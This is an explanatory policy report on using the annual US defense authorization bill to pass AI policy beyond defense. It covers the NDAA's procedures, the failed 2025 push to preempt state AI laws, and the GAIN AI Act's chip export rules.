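# Should the Annual US Defense Bill Carry Major AI Policy Beyond Defense?

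## How the defense bill works and what AI policy it carried before 2025

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law that sets US defense policy and authorizes defense spending. Each act is named for the fiscal year it covers, and Congress wrote the fiscal 2026 act in 2025. It is called a "must-pass" bill because leaders of both parties expect to enact it even when other bills fail. Lawmakers therefore try to attach riders, which are measures on other subjects that would be hard to pass alone.

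In 2025 and 2026, several of these riders concerned artificial intelligence. One would have overridden state AI laws. Another, the GAIN AI Act, dealt with sales of advanced chips, and a third limited US investment in Chinese technology. Lawmakers have since proposed a group of chip export bills for the fiscal 2027 act. Whether each measure is good policy is a separate question from whether it belongs in a defense bill, which depends a good deal on how Congress assembles the bill and what it has put there before.

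The NDAA authorizes programs and sets the terms on which the Pentagon runs them, but separate appropriations acts supply the money. The fiscal 2026 NDAA, the 65th consecutive annual act, supports $900.6 billion in defense funding by the Senate Armed Services Committee's count.

The defense bill passes every year partly because many military authorities expire if Congress does not renew them. It also carries things few members want to vote against, such as pay raises for troops. *Defense Primer* (2025), from the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research office of Congress, gives another reason that is probably just as important: the committees follow the same procedures and schedules year after year. Even so, since fiscal 1977 the act has become law an average of 45 days after its deadline, the start of the fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026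 NDAA* (2026). The fiscal 2026 act took 78 days. Presidents vetoed the bills for fiscal 1979, 1989, 1996, 2008, 2016 and 2021, but Congress still enacted a law each time, usually by passing a revised bill.

### From committee draft to final vote

The defense bill starts in the House and Senate Armed Services Committees, which hold hearings on the president's budget request and then draft separate bills. At a meeting called a markup, each committee debates its draft and votes on amendments. The House committee approved its fiscal 2026 bill 55–2 in July 2025. The Senate committee, which does most of its markup in closed session, approved its own 26–1.

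An outside measure can enter at this first stage, either in the chair's draft or as a committee amendment. In the House, if a provision falls within another committee's jurisdiction, the Armed Services Committee typically requires a letter from that committee's chair waiving the right to have the bill referred there. Without the letter, the whole defense bill could be held up while a second committee reviewed it.

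Members can next add policy when the bill reaches the floor. The House Rules Committee decides which amendments members may offer, sometimes hundreds of them, and the House adopts many in batches. The Senate usually works through unanimous consent agreements, so one senator can hold up an amendment that nearly everyone else accepts. Senators have still added substantial policy from outside defense through floor amendments, including a 2023 measure on US investment in China. For fiscal 2026, the House passed its bill 231–196 in September, and the Senate passed a different one 77–20 in October.

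Then the two chambers have to agree on a single text. The chairs and senior minority members of the two Armed Services Committees lead that negotiation, and party leaders join for the hardest disputes. Bloomberg Government's *Top Republican Says Compromise Defense Policy Bill Out Next Week* (2025) calls the four committee leaders the "Big Four". This is the last and busiest stage for adding riders. During the final week of bargaining in December 2025, the Washington Examiner's *IVF, China, and housing* reported that disputes over fertility treatment, housing supply and US investment in China were still holding up the bill, while the White House pressed for new powers to counter drones.

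The Armed Services leaders released the fiscal 2026 compromise bill on December 8. The House approved it two days later, 312–112, and the Senate followed on December 17, 77–20. President Trump signed it the next day. Once the compromise was released, a member who wanted the military provisions but objected to a rider could only vote yes or no on the whole bill. That is a large part of why sponsors like riders and opponents dislike them.

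### What the rules say about unrelated matter

House rules require amendments to be germane, meaning on the subject of the bill, while the Senate requires this in only four situations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House and Senate Rules of Procedure* (2008). But a House majority can set its own rules aside. The House Rules Committee's terms for the fiscal 2026 debate waived all points of order (formal objections that members use to enforce rules) against considering the bill and against its provisions.

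A second set of limits applies when the chambers settle their differences in a conference committee, a formal panel drawn from both. Conferees are supposed to stay within what the two chambers sent them. Senate Rule XXVIII lets any senator object to a provision "airdropped" into the conference text, and if the objection succeeds, the Senate strikes the provision and sends the rest back to the House. Keeping the provision takes three-fifths of the Senate, normally 60 votes. But Senate precedent allows new matter that is "reasonably related" to either chamber's version, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Rules Restricting the Content of Conference Reports* (2017). Because the two defense bills run to a thousand pages or so, many provisions pass that test, which weakens the rule.

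Congress has mostly skipped the conference in recent years. For fiscal 2022, 2023, 2025 and 2026, the Armed Services leaders negotiated informally and put the result into an unrelated bill that had already passed the Senate or the House. In 2025, the House replaced the text of a Senate bill, S. 1071, with the defense compromise and sent it back to the Senate. That made the compromise an amendment between the two chambers, which Rule XXVIII does not cover.

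The Congressional Research Service's *Amendments Between the Houses* (2026) describes conference rules that do not apply to informal negotiations. A conference must hold at least one public meeting, and a majority of each chamber's conferees must sign the report. Leaders can appoint members of other committees as conferees for the parts of the bill in their field, and in the House those members' signatures count for those parts. Senate rules also require the report to be public for 48 hours before a vote. In informal negotiations, Congress never formally identifies the negotiators. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2022 NDAA* (2021), the committees released the fiscal 2022 compromise in December 2021 and the House passed it the same day, 363–70, although the Senate had never passed its own version.

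Neither chamber may amend a conference report, but under the informal route each may in principle amend the other's amendments. Leaders easily block such changes. The House majority adopts a rule that bars floor changes. The Senate majority leader can "fill the tree", which means offering every permitted amendment himself so that no one else can offer one. These amendments are often trivial, such as moving the law's effective date by a day. He still needs 60 votes to end debate if senators resist.

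The switch weakened the limits somewhat less than a list of lost safeguards suggests, because the House routinely waived its restrictions on conference reports too. In practice, the switch removed the chance for a separate Senate vote on an airdropped provision and the formal role of the other committees. No rule at this stage keeps out a measure that neither chamber has voted on, such as the override of state AI laws that Republican leaders considered in late 2025.

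### The four-corners custom

By custom, negotiators ordinarily expect four people to consent before an outside measure joins the final NDAA: the chair and senior minority member of the House committee that handles the subject, and their two Senate counterparts. This is called a four-corners agreement. For export controls, the Senate counterparts are the leaders of the Banking Committee.

No rule of either chamber requires this. The closest regular committee procedure is the House waiver letter, which involves only a House chair and gives the minority and the Senate no say. Party leaders who want a measure badly enough can proceed without one corner's agreement, but they have reasons not to. The Armed Services leaders are not experts in housing finance or chip licensing, and they need a wide majority for the defense bill, so a disputed rider puts the bill at risk.

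The defense bill can carry very large measures unrelated to defense. The fiscal 2015 act, *H.R. 3979*, included a package of public lands laws with no particular connection to the armed forces. The chairs and ranking members of the natural resources committees in both chambers had negotiated the package, according to the House summary of the bill.

The custom can also block them. In late 2025 Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Banking Committee, wanted the defense bill to carry a bipartisan package to increase the housing supply. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Maxine Waters, the senior Democrats on the Senate and House committees, agreed, as did the White House. Representative French Hill, the Republican chair of House Financial Services, wanted his committee to have its say first. The package was left out despite the support of three of the four committee leaders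 and the president, as National Mortgage News reported in *Housing falls out of must-pass defense spending package*. It is hard to know how much the custom mattered, since a House chair from the majority party would have had plenty of leverage without it.

### Military AI policy and everything else

Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, most successful federal lawmaking on AI has come through the defense bill (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). But most of those provisions instruct the Pentagon on its own use of AI.

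*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 act. One creates a committee of senior defense officials to plan for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence. Another orders a standard method for assessing the AI models the Defense Department uses, due in June 2027, and assessments of major systems by January 2028. A third requires the department to tell Congress within 30 days when it waives its policy on autonomous weapons. Congress had already required a briefing on any change to that policy in the fiscal 2024 act, and annual reports on the weapons approved under it in the fiscal 2025 act. Nobody seriously disputes that provisions like these belong in a defense bill.

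One workable way to separate military policy from broader policy is to ask whom a provision binds. An order to the secretary of defense is military policy. A limit on what chipmakers may sell abroad, where investors may put money, or what state legislatures may enact affects people who have no dealings with the Pentagon. Other committees normally handle such limits.

Purchasing rules fall between defense policy and broader policy. The fiscal 2026 act directs the Defense Department to write security standards for AI systems and apply them to its contractors. It also bars the department from using models made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both provisions set conditions on what the military buys, but a large enough customer can change a market by setting such conditions. The fiscal 2019 act went further, effectively banning the whole federal government from using equipment from the Chinese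 telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE.

A measure can have a national security purpose and still reach beyond defense. The Commerce Department, for example, runs export controls, which bind private sellers. Export controls also provide the strongest precedents for putting AI policy beyond defense in the NDAA.

### The fiscal 2019 and fiscal 2021 acts

Trump signed the fiscal 2019 act on August 13, 2018. Its Title XVII contained two major laws on trade and investment. One, the Export Control Reform Act, gave the Commerce Department a permanent legal basis for controlling exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Presidents had maintained those controls largely under emergency powers since the previous statute lapsed in 2001. The new law also required the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that needed controls. The Commerce Department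 used this law to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022.

The other law, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act, strengthened the interagency committee that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks. The law let the committee also examine certain real estate deals and some minority stakes in companies with critical technology or sensitive personal data.

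Congress knew it was passing both laws. The Senate Banking Committee had unanimously approved its investment bill in May 2018, and the House had passed its version as a separate bill in June, 400–2. Congress then settled the final text in a formal conference. The fiscal 2019 act therefore supports the claim that the NDAA can carry large laws governing private companies, but it offers little support for the claim that such laws can bypass the committees in charge.

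The fiscal 2021 act carried the first broad civilian AI law, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, as its Division E. This law set up a White House office to coordinate federal AI work, created an advisory committee, and authorized research institutes through the National Science Foundation. It also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Eddie Bernice Johnson and Frank Lucas, the chair and the senior Republican of the House Science Committee, had introduced the AI legislation in March 2020.

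The civilian AI law drew little notice at the time. The Office of Rep. Norcross' *Conference Report on H.R. 6395* (2020), a summary for House members, lists only some changes to the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center under artificial intelligence. One reason may be that the civilian law required so little of anyone outside government. It funded and coordinated research, put no duties on AI companies, and left state law alone, so it is a weak precedent for overriding state AI laws.

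The public fight over that year's act concerned Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Trump wanted Congress to use the bill to repeal it. He pushed for this at the start of December 2020, when the conferees had almost finished, and they left the repeal out. He also objected to a commission that would remove Confederate names from military property. He vetoed the bill on December 23.

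The House overrode the president's veto 322–87 on December 28, and the Senate did so 81–13 on January 1, 2021, both well above the required two-thirds. It was the only override of his first term. The president had tried to make the defense bill conditional on a late, contested change to technology law, but large majorities in both chambers, including many Republicans, enacted the bill without it.

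## The attempt to override state AI laws, November and December 2025

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's tax and spending bill. Only Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, had led the Senate effort for the moratorium, which began as a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Its supporters later cut it to five years and limited it to states seeking federal broadband grants, according to *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium* (Lima-Strong, 2025).

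The odd link to broadband came from the Senate's budget rules. A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but its provisions have to concern spending or revenue. Cruz therefore offered states $500 million for AI development on the condition that they not regulate AI companies heavily. Democrats believed the wording would also let the Commerce Department take back some of the $42.45 billion already in the broadband program (*Scalise*, Broadband Breakfast, 2025).

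The defense bill had no such restriction, but it would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, so supporters of the moratorium would need Democrats as well as Republicans. In July, they could have won with Republican votes alone, but nearly every Republican voted against them.

### From Scalise's proposal to his retreat

On November 17, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told Punchbowl News that Republican leaders were considering using the NDAA to pass preemption, a federal override of state AI laws. Both chambers had already passed their defense bills without a preemption provision. Trump endorsed the idea the next evening, writing on social media, "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill" (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

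David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, led the push with Scalise. They mainly wanted to prevent regulation in New York and California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). The White House also had a fallback, a draft executive order against state AI laws, which a news outlet published on November 19. Republican leaders reportedly asked Trump to hold the order back while they tried to override the laws through the defense bill, according to an article in The Hill that the blog Spiegelstuff (2025) reposted.

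Talks ran through the Thanksgiving recess. On December 2 Senate Majority Leader John Thune said both sides were "kind of dug in". Scalise told reporters the same day that the defense bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit". PYMNTS, citing The Hill, quotes him calling it a bill "that you have to build a separate coalition on". The compromise text came out a few days later without preemption, and Trump signed an executive order on December 11.

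### What the language might have been

Nobody published an official text of the proposed ban. Even its scope and length were unknown in the first week, as MacKenzie noted in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors AI regulation.

Several versions seem to have been under discussion by November 20, ranging from a limited form of preemption to language copied from California's new AI law, according to Axios' *Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws* (2025). Some drafts would have replaced state rules with a narrow set of federal standards, Bloomberg reported in a story carried by Insurance Journal. Republican leaders also considered adding rules to protect children online, according to Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* (2025).

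California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and file summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. A federal copy of that law would have extended those duties to the whole country, while a plain moratorium would have suspended them without replacing them.

Most opponents assumed they were fighting the summer's moratorium again, and they were probably about right. After the defeat, Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) described the failed proposal as overriding most state AI laws without adding any federal framework. The defense bill was a poor way to settle the question, because if negotiators had put the language into the compromise, House members would have had only a few days to read it before voting, with no hearing or markup on it in either chamber.

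### The case for a single national rule

Supporters mostly argued that companies could not work under 50 sets of rules. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and the Congressional Progressive Caucus, a group of left-wing House Democrats who opposed preemption, counted around 100 measures adopted in 38 states.

Some of these laws do set different standards. Colorado's, then due to take effect in June 2026, requires "reasonable care" against discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions about people, and it defines discrimination by its effects. A Texas law due in January 2026 prohibits only intentional discrimination, and unequal effects alone are not enough to prove intent. GovTech's *White House Continues Push for AI Regulations Ban* describes both laws. A company selling the same hiring software in both states could comply with the Texas law and still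 violate Colorado's, so it would probably design the software to meet the stricter law. Republicans on Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee had complained about this in June, writing in *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race* that a single state should not be able to set AI rules for the entire country.

Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who wrote his state's AI safety bill, told Tech Brew that he did not want a patchwork of state laws in the long run either. But he said state lawmakers had been working together to keep their laws fairly uniform, and that the proposal in Congress sought to ban state action without setting a federal standard. The two sides disagreed more about what states could do until Congress wrote national rules than about whether national rules would be better.

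The second argument concerned China. White House aides believed that the US lead in AI was narrow and that state laws could slow American companies enough to lose it, according to Semafor's *Democrats fighting to preserve states' ability to regulate AI* (2025). This was the only real connection to defense that supporters offered. It was largely a prediction, since the California and Colorado laws that worried them most were not yet in force. In his post warning that states were threatening AI's growth, Trump also boasted that AI investment was making the US economy the "HOTTEST" in the world.

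Neither argument is a reason to put the policy in a defense bill. Supporters chose the NDAA mostly because few other bills were certain to pass before the end of the year. Trump was willing to take a separate bill, and Scalise, after giving up on the NDAA, said he was looking at "other places". When Congress is gridlocked, supporters of a good policy can fairly look for a bill that will pass, but it is hard to blame gridlock for the failure of an idea that a Republican Senate had just rejected 99–1.

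### Who lobbied, and what they spent

Meta, OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued for a federal standard that would override state AI laws. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta spent $6.5 million on federal lobbying, Google $3.4 million and OpenAI $890,000, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* puts full-year spending at $26.29 million for Meta, $16.62 million for Google's parent company Alphabet and $2.99 million for OpenAI. Andreessen Horowitz spent $1.3 million in the third quarter, the first time its quarterly spending exceeded $1 million, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

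These totals cover everything the companies lobbied on, including children's online safety and chip exports, so they can't show how much any company spent on preemption. OpenAI's lobbying spending fell slightly in the quarter of the NDAA fight.

On November 24, in the middle of the negotiations, Build American AI began a $10 million advertising campaign for a uniform national approach to AI, according to Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super-PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations*. The group, which does not have to name its donors, is the nonprofit offshoot of Leading the Future, a political fund that had raised more than $100 million for the 2026 elections. The fund's backers include Andreessen Horowitz, the AI search company Perplexity, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Trump had endorsed preemption shortly after Build American AI's director,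 Nathan Leamer, visited the White House, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*, but the timing alone doesn't show that Leamer persuaded him.

The other side also had money, though less of it. AI safety advocates were trying to raise $50 million for their own election groups, with likely support from executives at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic had endorsed California's law, and it spent $840,000 on lobbying that quarter, nearly as much as OpenAI.

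### The opponents

Opponents often argued both that preemption was bad policy and that the defense bill was the wrong place for it. One way to separate these arguments is to ask who would still have objected if Congress had considered the same text as a standalone bill.

On November 25, 36 attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders to oppose a moratorium on state AI laws. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* lists signers from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. They included the attorneys general of Louisiana, Scalise's home state, and Mississippi, the home state of the Senate Armed Services chair. The signers argued that states were already dealing with deepfakes, AI-assisted scams and chatbots that behave inappropriately with children, and that a federal ban would stop them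 from responding quickly to new risks. They asked Congress to work with the states on federal rules instead. Nearly all of these arguments would apply equally to a moratorium in a separate bill.

Rob Bonta, the California attorney general, sent his own letter urging Congress to keep the NDAA to national defense and the welfare of service members. A separate bill would have met that objection. But he also wanted any federal AI law to be "a floor, not a ceiling" (California Attorney General's office, 2025). On that view, states must always be free to go further, so even strong federal standards would not justify preemption.

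More than 290 state lawmakers signed their own letter opposing the override. According to MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*, the first 280 signers were 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent, from 43 states. They wrote that constituents regularly raised concerns with them about online harms, scams against older people and AI's effects on work, and that states needed to keep the authority to act. The letter named the NDAA because the override was being proposed there, but a separate bill would have removed the same authority.

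Florida Governor Ron DeSantis came out against preemption on November 18, citing data centers' use of power and water among other things, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders's position was less clear. She had opposed the summer moratorium because it would strip states of their right to regulate AI, and Axios expected her to resist the new version. But when a reporter asked about its return, her office said only that she supported Trump's leadership on AI and also wanted to protect Americans, according to Adams (2025) in *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA*. Both governors had objected on the grounds of state authority, which a separate bill would have threatened just as much.

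Republican opponents in Congress also talked mainly about the states. "Federalism must be preserved," said Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia in a statement quoted by The Washington Stand. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called the provision "terrible" and said it should stay out of the bill. Neither objection depended on the provision being in the defense bill.

Democrats put more emphasis on the lack of federal rules. Representative Doris Matsui of California and about 80 other House Democrats wrote in a letter that Congress should not freeze state safeguards while there were "no meaningful federal protections in place". They also objected to using a must-pass bill to bypass public debate and the regular committee process (Rep. Matsui's office, 2025). A separate bill that went through committee would have addressed only the second objection. The Progressive Caucus formally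 opposed putting preemption in the NDAA after a supermajority vote of its members, but its reasons concerned consumer protection and civil rights. On December 3, the day after Scalise's retreat, another group of House members wrote that the ban would be inconsistent with the purpose of the NDAA and would wipe out protections for women and girls against AI-assisted harassment (Rep. Ross's office, 2025).

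Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat on the Commerce Committee, left more room for a deal. He told reporters it would be "one thing" if Congress set a federal standard that preempted the states, but he saw this proposal as stopping the states while Congress worked out what to do. Changing the text might have met his objection, but moving the proposal to a separate bill would not have.

**Advocacy groups and unions.** Roughly 250 organizations signed a letter dated November 19, reproduced in Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025). They included labor unions such as the Service Employees International Union and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, civil-rights groups such as the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media and Fairplay, and AI-safety groups such as Encode AI. The signers warned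 that a company could escape accountability even for harm it had deliberately designed into an algorithm, and that without state transparency rules, officials would struggle to enforce even general laws on negligence or discrimination. The first claim was too confident, because the signers had no text to work from and some of the drafts contained federal standards. The second is more persuasive, because a regulator who cannot see how a system makes decisions will have trouble proving that it discriminates.

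These groups called the use of the defense bill sneaky, but few of them would have accepted the policy in another form. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote that its concerns would remain whether the proposal came in the NDAA, a standalone bill or an executive order.

### The leaders of the Armed Services committees

Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chairs the House committee and was one of the four lead negotiators of the compromise text, objected to the procedure. "I'm going to be opposed to that," he told Politico. He said negotiators had historically added outside measures when the "four corners" of the committees of jurisdiction agreed, and he understood that they did not agree here. The Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push* gives his full answer.

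Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, objected to the policy itself. He told Semafor that states had to take the lead because Washington had not yet come up with suitable legislation. He also called the proposal a giveaway to large technology companies. Reed said he would "absolutely" try to keep it out of the bill, but he expected party leaders to make the final decision.

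Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chairs the Senate committee, declined to comment on November 19 and said the next day that he hadn't "been focusing on" the issue. Adam Smith of Washington, the senior Democrat on the House committee, did not mention preemption in his statement when Trump signed the act. He wrote that the law included provisions he had opposed, without naming any (House Armed Services Committee Democrats, *Smith Statement on the FY26 NDAA Being Signed Into Law*, 2025).

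Of the objections from these four leaders, only Rogers's would have disappeared if preemption had been a separate bill. His objection was still substantive, because the four-corners custom gives the minority party on the relevant committees a say, and a separate bill would have needed minority votes in the Senate anyway. Rogers later attributed the problem to lost momentum and a lack of support for the proposal. Two other Republicans on the Armed Services committees had different doubts. Representative Rob Wittman of Virginia thought some state laws were "really impeding" AI, but he did not want to remove them without a thoughtful framework to replace them. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota suggested building national policy partly from the states' ideas.

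Some Democrats who would have rejected preemption alone might have accepted it to get the NDAA passed. On November 20, Senators Edward Markey and Elizabeth Warren, both Massachusetts Democrats, tried to prevent this by asking their Democratic colleagues to commit to voting against the entire NDAA if it included the moratorium. They wrote that "Democrats have direct control over whether the AI moratorium is enacted into law" (Markey and Warren, 2025).

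Democrats and the independents who sit with them held 47 Senate seats, more than the 41 votes needed to block most bills. Nobody knows how many would have followed through, because a vote against the defense bill is uncomfortable for many senators, but the threat only had to make the risk look real. *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* (Everett, 2025) reported on December 1 that a person familiar with the negotiations told Semafor the moratorium was a "red line" for Democrats, and that congressional leaders were not willing to let the dispute sink the defense bill.

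Transformer, a publication on AI policy, blamed the defeat on the lack of a serious federal standard. That seems right but incomplete. A standard might have won the support of people like Schatz and Wittman, but supporters would have had to negotiate its contents with Democrats, and two weeks at the end of the defense bill's schedule left very little time for that.

### The executive order

Trump's December 11 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), gave the attorney general 30 days to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the state laws it considered "onerous". States with laws on that list would lose access to broadband money left over after networks are built, about $21 billion across all states and territories. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on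 their own grants. Trump also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

The order did not cancel or suspend any state law, although Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, described it as a moratorium. The power to preempt state AI laws belongs to Congress, not the president, as Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CQ Roll Call when the draft leaked. He thought the lawsuits would probably fail and that the real purpose was to make state legislators hesitate. The defense bill would have given the White House a binding override that did not depend on winning in court.

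The order responded to one of the opponents' main worries by directing Trump's advisers to propose a federal law that would leave alone state rules on child safety, data centers and the states' own use of AI. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium as a temporary measure, hoped these exceptions would reassure people that states would keep areas of their own to regulate, according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a 'long-term solution,' lawmaker says* (2026). But the exceptions apply only to the proposed law, so they do not prevent the task force from suing over a state's child-safety law.

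Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by June 2026 the White House was negotiating with Senator Marsha Blackburn over a new package that paired preemption with protections for children online. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had opposed the 2025 moratorium.

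## Chip sales and investment in China in the fiscal 2026 bill

Neither chamber's defense bill contained the override of state AI laws that Republican leaders tried to add to the compromise text, but the bill that the Senate passed on October 9, 2025, included two measures on China. The GAIN AI Act would have given American customers first claim on advanced AI chips, and the FIGHT China Act limited US investment in Chinese technology. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) lists both among the bill's contents. The House bill had neither. In December the negotiators dropped the chip measure and kept a version of the investment limits.

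Both measures went beyond defense. A strict rule against such provisions would have excluded both, so it can't be the reason only one survived.

### How the GAIN AI Act would have worked

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Senator Warren sponsored the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act. In early September Senator Wicker, the Armed Services chair, included it in his amendment to the defense bill, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025). Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) describes the package containing the act as a set of noncontroversial amendments. The Senate accepted the package by unanimous consent, so senators never voted on the chip measure by itself.

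The Congressional Record (2025) has the text that Banks and Warren filed on September 2. Some wording may have changed before the Senate passed its version in October, but Baker Botts' *“America First” for AI Chips* describes the same main requirements in that version.

The text covered advanced chips, which it defined by computing power or data speed. The government scores a chip's "total processing performance" by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. Dividing that score by the chip's area in square millimeters gives its performance density. A chip counted as advanced if it reached a score of 2,400 and a density of 1.6, or a score of 1,600 and a density of 3.2. It could also qualify on data speed alone, for example with memory that moves 1,400 gigabytes per second.

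The data-speed test would have covered the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China to stay within earlier export limits. The H20 scores just under 2,400, but its memory moves about 4,000 gigabytes per second.

To export one of these chips to China, a seller would have needed a license from the Commerce Department. With its application, the seller had to certify that it had announced the planned sale, including the price and quantity, and had given Americans at least 15 business days to ask for some or all of the chips on the same terms. Americans who asked had to get preference. The seller also had to certify that:

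- it had no backlog of American requests for that chip or a comparable one;
- it could not foresee the export causing a backlog or taking production capacity away from American customers;
- it was not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms.

If a seller could not certify all of this, the Commerce Department had to deny the license. The same rules applied to other countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo, and to countries that US intelligence believed hosted or intended to host military or intelligence facilities linked to an embargoed country.

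The backlog rule was much stricter than the right of first refusal. Suppose a chipmaker agrees to sell 10,000 chips to a Chinese company for $12,000 each. It posts the offer and waits 15 business days, and an American startup asks for 4,000 at that price. The chipmaker has to serve the startup first, and can then apply to export the other 6,000. But if an American cloud company is also waiting for 500 comparable chips it ordered months ago, the chipmaker has a backlog. It cannot make the certification, and the Commerce Department has to refuse the license for all 6,000.

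Even a complete certification would not have guaranteed a license. The September text also included a nonbinding statement that the Commerce Department should deny licenses for chips scoring 4,800 or more, even if no American buyer wanted them.

In early November, after the Senate had approved the measure as noncontroversial and passed its defense bill, Banks, Warren and four other senators introduced a version with substantial fixes as a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). The new bill defined "backlog", which the September text had not, as a documented order that the seller could not fill within normal commercial lead times. It required American buyers to take real steps toward completing a purchase within 15 business days, so that they could not block an export with an idle request. It also excluded chips for uses other than data centers.

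### Whether American buyers were short of chips

Banks called the measure "simply an American first amendment" on Steve Bannon's podcast. Warren said in a statement that small businesses and startups should not have to wait in line behind Chinese technology giants (Taipei Times, 2025). According to the September text, demand for advanced chips "far exceeds the supply" and Americans were waiting many months for them.

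Supporters also wanted to limit what China could buy. Americans for Responsible Innovation backed the measure while the Trump administration was loosening controls on the H20 and considering the same for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, as MacKenzie noted in *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*. Nvidia was developing a Blackwell chip for China that would be more powerful than the H20. For these supporters, a rule that made exports harder was useful even if American customers were getting all the chips they wanted.

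Nvidia denied that there was a shortage. "We never deprive American customers in order to serve the rest of the world," the company said. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in July 2025 that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, relied on both statements in *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers*.

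Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) offers better evidence, from companies that buy chips. In late October, Amazon's chief executive told investors that the bottleneck was perhaps power, though it might move to chips at some point. Microsoft's chief financial officer said her company had been short of space or power, not really of chips. But these are two of the world's largest customers, so their experience is weak evidence about the startups and universities that the sponsors said they wanted to help. Neither side seems to have produced good figures on how long those buyers waited.

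If Nvidia was right about supply, the certification might have caused it little more than paperwork and delay. But that depended on what counted as a backlog, and under the September text a regulator could perhaps have treated an ordinary queue of orders as one.

Microsoft supported the measure, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it*, a summary of a Nextgov/FCW report. Microsoft's support is a little surprising, given what its finance chief had said about chips. One possible reason is that the November bill would have let approved American companies send chips to their own data centers in most foreign countries without certain licenses, provided they kept most of their computing power in the United States. A cloud company would benefit from that exemption whether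 or not chips were scarce.

The opponents had other arguments besides supply:

- **Protectionism.** CSIS objected that the measure would ration older chips that posed no security threat, in order to favor American buyers. It compared the plan to the Biden administration's "diffusion rule", a worldwide system of chip export limits that Trump had rescinded in May 2025.
- **Lost sales.** CSIS also expected licensing delays to help Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, and lower foreign revenue to leave American chipmakers with less money for research.
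- **Weaker bargaining.** Brookings argued that foreign buyers would offer less if they knew an American could take over a deal at the last minute.

The bargaining problem was worse under the September text, which required sellers to reveal their prices. The November bill exempted them from publishing prices, customer names or contract terms. The argument about Huawei depends on how quickly Chinese companies could replace American chips, and neither group's article settles that.

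### How the chip measure was lost

David Sacks, who later led the White House push for preemption, urged Senate Republicans in September to drop the chip measure. The administration worried that the measure would undermine its strategy of selling American technology widely abroad and conflict with recent deals on chip sales to China, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). Senate Republicans kept the measure in their bill.

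Representative John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, had submitted similar language to the House Rules Committee in September, but the House passed its defense bill without it. That left the decision to the negotiators, who omitted the measure after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia, according to Lawfare.

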